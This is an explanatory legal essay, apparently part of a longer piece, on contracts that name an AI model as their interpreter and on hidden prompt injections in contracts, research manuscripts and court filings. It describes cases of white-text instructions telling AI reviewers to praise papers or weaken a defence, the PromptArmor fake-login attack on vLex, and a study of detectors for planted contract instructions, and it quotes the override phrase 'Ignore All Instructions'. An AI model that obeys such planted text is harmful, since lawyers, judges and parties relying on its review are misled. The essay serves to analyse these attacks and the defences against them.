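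A clause could instead name a panel of models, but the parties would need a rule for when the models disagree. In Arbel and Hoffman's test on 119 contracts with a missing clause, the panel gave an answer only if at least four of its six models chose it. No answer met that threshold on eight contracts, or about 7%. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that the parties argue such cases in the ordinary way. Even when the models agree, their agreement is not an independent check, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

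### The nearest thing in use

No publicly available signed contract seems to name a model as its interpreter. Hoffman guesses that clauses naming one will catch on first in arbitration, where the parties have a private decision-maker, instead of a court, settle their dispute.

The closest existing arrangement is in the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026). An AI system summarises each side's case, the parties comment on the summaries, and the system drafts a decision. A human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the service began with two-party construction disputes and used a system trained on the association's past construction awards.

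These rules don't name a model, and they require consent after the dispute has begun. A company that has agreed to ordinary arbitration through the association can refuse the AI process when someone files a claim against it, and the case then goes through the standard procedure. A choice-of-model clause would bind the company from the day it signed, before it knew what the dispute would be about.

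More specific clauses may follow. The law firm Troutman, in *The AI Arbitrator*, expects parties to try clauses that allow AI arbitration only for certain cases, such as two-party disputes below a stated amount. Arbel and Hoffman mention that the Legal Context Protocol, a new technical standard, might include choice-of-model language. The National Law Review's *AAA Launches AI Ambassador Program as Dispute Resolution Enters the Agentic Era* describes the protocol as a way to record the terms that software agents accept when they buy things. Parties can use it to identify the governing law and a way to resolve disputes, but it doesn't dictate any terms.

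### Testing the draft before signing

If courts enforced choice-of-model clauses, both sides would have good reason to run the draft through the named model before signing. CKS and Milo's, the companies in the bottle dispute, could have asked what would happen to bottles made based on a forecast, and added a clause if they disliked the answer. Arbel and Hoffman expect this kind of testing to remove many of the gaps that companies now leave by accident. That would save money, because adding a sentence to a draft costs much less than litigating over its absence.

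The gaps that remained would mostly be deliberate. Sometimes both sides would have seen the model's prediction and been content with it, and Arbel and Hoffman would then treat their silence as though they had written the prediction into the contract. At other times one side would have disliked the prediction but kept quiet to save the deal. Suppose the model predicts that Milo's must pay for the extra bottles. The finance director at Milo's privately objects, but decides that the prediction is probably right and signs. Hoffman compares enforcing the prediction in such a case to "awarding the pot to whoever liked the machine's guess".

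The signed contract would look the same either way. Arbel and Hoffman therefore suggest letting each side demand the other's drafting records, to find out what it asked the model, what the model predicted, and whether anyone raised the point and dropped it. They acknowledge the counterargument that a party who dislikes a legal default but signs without changing it is normally bound by it. That seems fair to Milo's, which knew about the prediction and could have asked for a different term. It is much less fair to someone who never saw the prediction or had no power to change the contract.

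### A hypothetical gym and its 200 wordings

A company can test wordings as well as gaps. Imagine a gym chain with 50,000 members who each pay $40 a month. The gym wants at least seven months' fees from every member, but it worries that a seven-month minimum will put people off. Its contract names a model to interpret it. The gym's staff write 200 versions of the cancellation term, run each one through that model 20 times, and keep this one:

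"You may cancel after six months with one month's notice."

In 19 of the 20 runs, the model's answer is that members can't give notice until six months have passed, so they must pay for seven. The gym also surveys 100 customers, and 70 of them think they can give notice in the fifth month and leave at the end of the sixth. If every member left as early as possible, the gym would collect an extra $2 million under its reading.

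The gym hides nothing, since its customers can see every word. The plan can work even if the model is good. If the model agrees with most customers on 95% of the 200 wordings, it still disagrees with them on ten, and if half of those favour the gym, the staff have five to choose from. A model's average accuracy is reassuring when the drafter chose the words without consulting it, but much less so when the drafter searched for the exceptions.

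It is unclear whether this would be easy in practice, because no one appears to have published an experiment that tunes a contract's wording to a model and then checks how people read it. The nearest evidence comes from Jonathan Choi's paraphrases of five contract disputes. Arbel and Hoffman calculated that GPT-4.1's verdict changed on at most 3% of the paraphrases in two of the disputes, but on between 28% and 52% in two others. Some paraphrases reworded the disputed term itself, so a drafter might find many useful wordings for some clauses and hardly any for others. But people might also have read some of those paraphrases differently from the original, in which case the model was right to change its verdict.

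Rizner and Krzus tested one visible clause, a liquidated-damages clause, which sets in advance what a party must pay for breaking the contract. Adding it made the models recommend breach more often, by 8.9 percentage points on average. The gym's plan depends on wording that sways a model without also swaying human readers. This result doesn't show that a drafter can find such wording, because earlier experiments found that people react to liquidated-damages clauses in the same way.

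### Which legal rules would help the members

*Contra proferentem* seems like the obvious rule to apply, because the gym wrote the term and most customers read it as the members do. Without other evidence of what the parties meant, the members would win whether or not the gym's reading is reasonable.

This works only if the court looks at how people read the term. A judge who relied on the model's 19 answers out of 20 would probably call the term clear and not apply the rule. The choice-of-model clause is a further obstacle, because Arbel and Hoffman's sample sends ambiguous terms to the model first, and its answer may leave no doubt to resolve against the gym. In a consumer contract, such a clause could work much like one that excludes *contra proferentem* altogether. A court could respond as the Kentucky Court of Appeals suggested in *McMullin* and apply the clause only to unintentional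 ambiguities.

Unconscionability is less promising. Under this doctrine, courts refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms, usually where the weaker party also had no real choice. An extra $40 is probably not grossly unfair, since the gym could have openly set a seven-month minimum. The members would have a better chance against the choice-of-model clause, especially if the gym tried several models before naming one.

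The duty of good faith generally governs how parties perform and enforce a contract, but the gym did its testing before any contract existed. The members would therefore have to argue that the gym acts in bad faith each time it demands the seventh payment, because it knows how most of them understood the term.

That knowledge matters more directly under another rule, set out in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. If two parties understood a term differently, and only one knew what the other took it to mean, the court adopts the meaning held by the party who didn't know. The gym's own survey would be excellent evidence that it knew how members read the term. Unfortunately, this gives a cautious gym a reason to test its wordings only on the model and not on customers. But the rule also covers a party who had reason to know the other's meaning,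 and the members could argue that a company that tried 200 wordings had reason to know theirs.

### What a court would need to see

| Evidence | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The gym's test log | Which wordings it tried and how it scored them | The gym may not have kept it |
| Drafts and internal messages | Whether staff wanted clarity or a seventh payment | Lawyers' advice may be confidential |
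| A survey of customers | How people read the term | It costs money, and the answers come after the dispute has begun |
| New runs of the model on close paraphrases | Whether the gym's reading depends on one odd wording | A model can be unstable even if nobody tuned the clause |

The number of tests proves little by itself, because a company looking for the clearest wording might also test 200 versions. The rejected versions would be more useful to a court. If the log includes "You must pay for at least seven months", which the model and the customers would both have interpreted correctly, the gym will struggle to explain why it chose the version that most customers misread.

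Arbel and Hoffman note that the parol evidence rule, which limits the use of earlier negotiations to change a written contract, could exclude this evidence. The rule has exceptions, including one for evidence of what the writing means. Cost may be a bigger obstacle, because no member will pay a lawyer to search the gym's files for a $40 dispute. A class action or a regulator could spread the cost. The test log would suit a class action because it would be the same for every member.

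### Disclosure and sanctions

Arbel and Hoffman also propose rules for model evidence in court. A party offering a model's answer would have to disclose the model and version, the prompt, the system instructions, the settings and the available tools. The other side could then run its own query, and the judge could order further tests or appoint a neutral expert. A judge who wanted to run the contract through a model privately would have to tell the parties beforehand. Arbel and Hoffman want "severe and visible" sanctions for fabricated answers, and they compare underhand manipulation of a model to bribing an expert witness.

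They believe that disclosure would largely enforce itself, since both sides have the contract and can check each other's results. That should work against an invented answer or a loaded prompt, but not against the gym, because members who ran the same model on the same term would get the gym's reading too. Sanctions are also a poor fit, because the gym fabricated no evidence and lawyers are supposed to choose words that favour their clients.

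The disclosure rule would have to cover the drafting stage to deal with tuned wording. If a company wrote a standard contract and wants to rely on a model's reading of it, a court could require the company to produce any tests it ran on the wording before signing. If the company had tested the wording but kept no log, the court could refuse to consider the model's answer. This rule wouldn't catch tests run on an employee's private account, but keeping a log would be little work for an honest company.

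### When a consumer can run the same model

The best argument for testing a contract before signing is that both sides can do it, so neither should be surprised later. That argument is convincing for CKS and Milo's, but a gym member would need access to the right version of the model and the agreed prompt, and would have to think to ask when the notice period starts. Few people even open the contract. Arbel and Hoffman cite a study of 48,154 people shopping for software online, in which only one or two in a thousand looked at the licence.

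Software agents could do the reading for them. In the American Arbitration Association's *How AI Is Changing Contract Law with Dave Hoffman*, a podcast interview, Hoffman doubts that this would change much. He thinks people are unlikely to develop views on such terms that they could pass on to an agent, and that firms are unlikely to let agents negotiate consumer contracts. A member whose agent discovered the seventh payment could still only accept the contract or find another gym. Her signature would show that she wanted to join, but hardly that she endorsed the model's reading. Running the model on the final term also wouldn't reveal the 199 versions the gym rejected.

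A consumer organisation could test a standard contract once and publish the results, which is more realistic than expecting each gym member to test it. Courts could also refuse to enforce the model's reading unless the gym had explained it to customers in plain words when they joined. The gym would then have to write "You will pay for at least seven months" on the sign-up page, which nobody would need a model to interpret.

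## Instructions hidden in documents that a model will read

A dishonest company could add text to a contract that only a model will read. Suppose a supplier's draft contract renews automatically for three years but contains a hidden instruction for any AI reviewer to report that it doesn't renew. The buyer's lawyer asks a chatbot whether the contract renews, is told that it doesn't, and advises the buyer to sign. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the instruction comes from a document rather than from the person using the model.

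### Why a model may follow text in a document

When a lawyer uploads a contract, its text joins the system prompt and the lawyer's question in one sequence of tokens. Software usually marks where each part begins, and developers train models to put the user's request ahead of anything in an attachment. But the markers are tokens too, and training makes a model more likely to follow this priority without guaranteeing that it will. An instruction-tuned model may respond to a request inside the contract much as it would to one from the lawyer.

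Most AI systems extract the characters stored in a PDF rather than viewing the page as a picture, as Daniel Sagin explains in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, an article for the bar association of the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso. The colour and size of the type hardly matter to the model, so it can read instructions in white type on a white page that a lawyer would not see.

### Research manuscripts and court filings

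In July 2025 Nikkei Asia found hidden text in research manuscripts from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*. The text told AI systems to review the papers favourably, in case referees gave the manuscripts to a chatbot instead of reading them. Zhicheng Lin identified 18 such manuscripts in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), and at least ten of them simply demanded a positive review. Some authors claimed they had set a trap for referees who used AI. Lin didn't accept this, because a trap would tell the model to refuse the task, not to praise the paper.

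The discovery showed that people were trying to influence models with hidden instructions, but it did not show that the instructions worked. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), which introduces a set of test files with hidden instructions, cites studies in which such text changed the scores and decisions models gave when reviewing papers.

On May 12, 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas fined two lawyers over hidden white text in a worker's claim, the first known penalty of this kind in a Brazilian court. The text instructed any AI system to contest the claim only superficially and not to challenge the documents. This seems aimed at the employer's lawyers, since the defendant contests a claim. The employer never responded, so there was no defence for the text to affect.

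Accounts differ on how the court found the text. Sagin credits the judge, who noticed oddities in the document and changed the font colour. Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* says that Galileu, an AI system in Brazil's labour courts, flagged the passage before the model processed it. Only the second account would be evidence that an automatic filter worked.

Three months later, a court in Connecticut dealt with a similar case, *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, filed a motion containing tiny white text that directed any AI model to agree with him and help reverse a clerk's ruling. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, Judge Walter Spader noticed that the filing had more white space than Elliott's others and ordered him to explain. Elliott responded by hiding more text in later filings, including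 a greeting on the morning of the hearing. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reports that he said he had been auditing the court's AI systems and that the later messages were a joke. Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings, so the instruction had no effect.

In December 2025, researchers at PromptArmor hid text in a document and asked Vincent, the assistant on the commercial legal research platform vLex, for the document's quotations. The hidden text made a fake login page appear over the chat window, and the page would have sent the attacker whatever the user typed. vLex has since fixed the flaw. The test shows that hidden text can do more than bias a summary, but it doesn't show how often such attacks work.

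### Detecting planted instructions in contracts

There appears to be no published figure for how often a model reviewing a contract follows a hidden instruction. The closest study is *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), by Heimann, Taylor and Jacob of the contract-review company Ivo AI. They tested detectors, which scan a document for planted instructions before another model reviews it. All the planted instructions were in visible type, so the tests showed whether detectors recognise the wording, not whether they find text that a person can't see.

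The researchers wrote nine instructions that steer an AI reviewer towards a false, empty or selectively sourced answer about service commitments, such as guaranteed uptime. They inserted each one into 60 contracts from a public collection and 60 from a private one. For each detector they calculated a score that compares the altered contracts with their own originals. A score of 1 means that the detector always rated the altered version as more suspicious, and 0.5 is what guessing would produce. They also counted false alarms on untouched contracts. These are some of the results for the public collection:

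| Detector | Score on altered contracts | Clean contracts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.000 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.969 | 5% |
| Horizon Labs | 0.888 | 12% |
| PIGuard | 0.795 | 12% |
| DistilBERT | 0.563 | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (small version) | 0.493 | 0% |

The bottom four are among the study's 11 specialised detectors. DistilBERT flagged every clean contract, while the small Prompt Guard avoided false alarms by flagging almost nothing. When the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of contracts, the best specialised detector caught 32% of the planted instructions in the public collection and 38% in the private one. A search for five patterns from well-known attacks caught 22%, with almost no false alarms.

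Opus raised no false alarms, but it may have been tested on only a small sample. Haiku wrongly flagged 5.00% of the public contracts and 1.67% of the private ones. Those percentages match three and one out of 60, but no whole number of contracts out of the full collections of 510 and 683. If Opus was also tested on only 60 clean contracts from each collection, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5%.

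The specialised detectors responded mostly to how an instruction was worded. They scored 504 sentences that varied in purpose, style and addressee. Adding a well-known attack phrase sharply raised most detectors' scores, unless the scores were already near the maximum, but most detectors scored harmful and harmless requests similarly. Some recognised an instruction on its own but missed it in a page of contract language. ProtectAI v1, for example, recognised three of the four bluntest instructions in isolation but flagged only 2% of the contracts that contained them.

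The study also included a harmless request for AI reviewers to mention the contract's effective date. Opus did not flag it, but Haiku did more than 80% of the time. A contract written in good faith may well address a model, as a choice-of-model clause does, and a detector like Haiku could mistake that clause for an attack.

Another group of planted sentences contained factual claims instead of instructions, for example that lawyers for both sides had already confirmed that the contract included no service commitments. The specialised detectors were useless against these, and the Claude models caught only some. Such a claim could be true, so the only way to judge it is to read the rest of the contract.

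### Showing the model only what a person sees

The most direct defence against hidden text is to give the model a picture of each page, or text that character-recognition software has read from it. Sagin says this defeats white type, but that few systems rely on it when a file already contains stored text. *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a technical note by CIJMG, the research centre of the Minas Gerais state courts, instead recommends filters that strip out hidden text. The law firm Alston & Bird suggests checking manually by pasting a PDF's text into a plain text editor and looking for anything unexpected.

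None of this would have stopped the instructions that Heimann and colleagues planted, because a person could see them. A busy lawyer can miss a sentence on page 80 of a contract even when it is visible. Character recognition also makes mistakes, and a misread decimal point in a contract can be expensive.

### Telling the model to ignore instructions in documents

Users can also tell the model to treat a document as material to analyse and never as a source of commands. Sagin calls this simple but effective, and CIJMG offers judges a ready-made prompt, but neither reports a test. The warning is only more text in the same sequence as the document, so it can make a model less likely to follow a planted instruction but cannot guarantee that it won't.

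A related experiment suggests that such fixes may be only partial. *J&H* (2025) inserted misleading expert opinions into criminal-law questions. Adding the relevant statute to the prompt made models more resistant but didn't solve the problem, and asking for step-by-step reasoning sometimes made it worse. The experiment tested false statements rather than hidden commands, and the models it used are now old.

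A worse problem with CIJMG's prompt is that it tells the model, if it detects a planted instruction, to draft an order fining the party the maximum amount and reporting the matter to prosecutors. Search Engine Journal cites a study that found hidden instructions in about 1% of 196,682 résumés. If the rate were the same for court filings, 10,000 filings would include 100 with hidden instructions. A model that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would draft 90 justified orders and 495 against people who had hidden nothing. The same note sensibly advises judges to ask the party about hidden text before imposing this kind of fine, and the prompt should have told the model to recommend that instead of drafting an order.

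### Second models and human reviewers

CIJMG also suggests having a second model check the first model's work. Heimann and colleagues tested a version in which Haiku screened every contract and Opus reviewed whatever Haiku flagged. On the private collection, the pair caught 90% of the nine instructions with no false alarms, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus alone.

Running one model on the contract's stored text and again on its visible text is more informative than asking several models the same question about the contract, since they would all receive the planted text and could all follow it. If the one model's answers repeatedly differ between the two versions, someone should find out why.

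CIJMG and Sagin both rely mainly on human review, which works if the reviewer goes back to the document. A judge who reads only a summary won't notice an argument that the model left out. Heimann and colleagues suggest checking each answer against the passage it cites, but when a model reports that a contract has no renewal clause, there is no passage to check. The buyer's lawyer would have to search the contract for the clause, which is the work the model was meant to save. The researchers would rather have a detector alert a lawyer than block the review, but warn that people stop paying attention to frequent false alarms.

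### What courts and bar associations have done

The Brazilian and American decisions both hold that the attempt is enough. In Parauapebas, the judge ruled that the lawyers committed the wrong when they filed the document, whether or not any software read it. The fine was 10% of the amount claimed, or about R$84,250 (roughly US$16,000). Brazilian law normally leaves it to the bar association to punish lawyers, but the judge fined these two directly, reasoning that sabotaging the court was not part of representing a client.

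Spader had no rule about hidden instructions to apply, so he relied on the good-faith certification that Connecticut requires with every filing and on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. He compared the hidden text to an *ex parte* communication, because the other side could not see or answer it. The comparison fits better here than it does for a judge who consults a chatbot, because here a party to the case was communicating secretly. Elliott lost the right to file electronically and must now bring paper copies to the clerk's office. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) presents this mild penalty as deliberately proportionate.

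Lawyers have also begun to face professional discipline. The judge in Parauapebas reported both lawyers to the bar. In June 2026 the bar association in Rondônia, another Brazilian state, provisionally suspended a lawyer it was investigating over hidden commands in a petition, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026). The suspension is a precaution, not a finding of guilt. CIJMG argues that hiding instructions in a filing could also be the crime of procedural fraud, but Sagin says this view is contested.

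Neither court ruled on contracts, and a supplier who hides text in a draft has not filed anything with a court. A lawyer who helped the supplier would still risk discipline, because American professional rules forbid deceit in private dealings as well as in litigation. Mondaq's *Sneaky Blinders* suggests that a company could face civil liability for hidden instructions in a business letter, but this is a commentator's prediction. Arguments about hidden text in contracts have to start from general principles.

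### Whether concealed text can bind anyone

A party normally agrees only to terms it had a reasonable chance to notice. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to enforce licence terms that users would have found only by scrolling down past a download button. White type is much harder to notice, so if the supplier had hidden a $5,000 fee in the contract that way, the buyer should not owe it. Arguing that the buyer's software had read the clause would not help the supplier much, because a chatbot is not the buyer's legal representative and the supplier hid the term from every human reader.

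Removing the hidden text doesn't help the buyer avoid the renewal, because the hidden line was never a term of the contract and the renewal clause was in plain view. Courts generally hold people to what they sign, whether or not they read it.

The buyer's best argument is misrepresentation. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, acting to keep someone from learning a fact is equivalent to telling them the fact isn't so. If the concealment led the buyer to sign, and the buyer was justified in relying on it, the buyer can cancel the contract. The supplier would reply that anyone could have read the clause. The *Restatement* is fairly lenient about a victim's carelessness, but a court might expect more from a company with lawyers than from a consumer.

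The buyer would also have to prove that the hidden line caused the wrong answer. Running the same model many times with and without the line would be good evidence, if the model is still available. If the lawyer had read the clause anyway, the claim would fail because the trick misled nobody, whereas in the court cases the attempt was enough.

Unconscionability is a weaker argument. The hidden line was an unfair surprise, but automatic renewal is common in business contracts and is hardly a grossly unfair term.

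*Contra proferentem* hardly helps the buyer, because it applies only to ambiguous terms and the renewal clause is clear. The hidden line interfered with the buyer's model but did not make the clause ambiguous. If a judge consulted a model and a hidden line made it report that an ambiguous term plainly favoured the supplier, the judge might never consider the rule.

The rule that courts read ambiguous terms against the drafter could reward the side that cheated. Imagine that a policyholder's broker hides an instruction in an insurer's standard form before returning it for signature. A judge later runs the form through a model, gets confused answers because of the instruction, and finds the policy ambiguous. The policyholder then wins because the insurer wrote the form.
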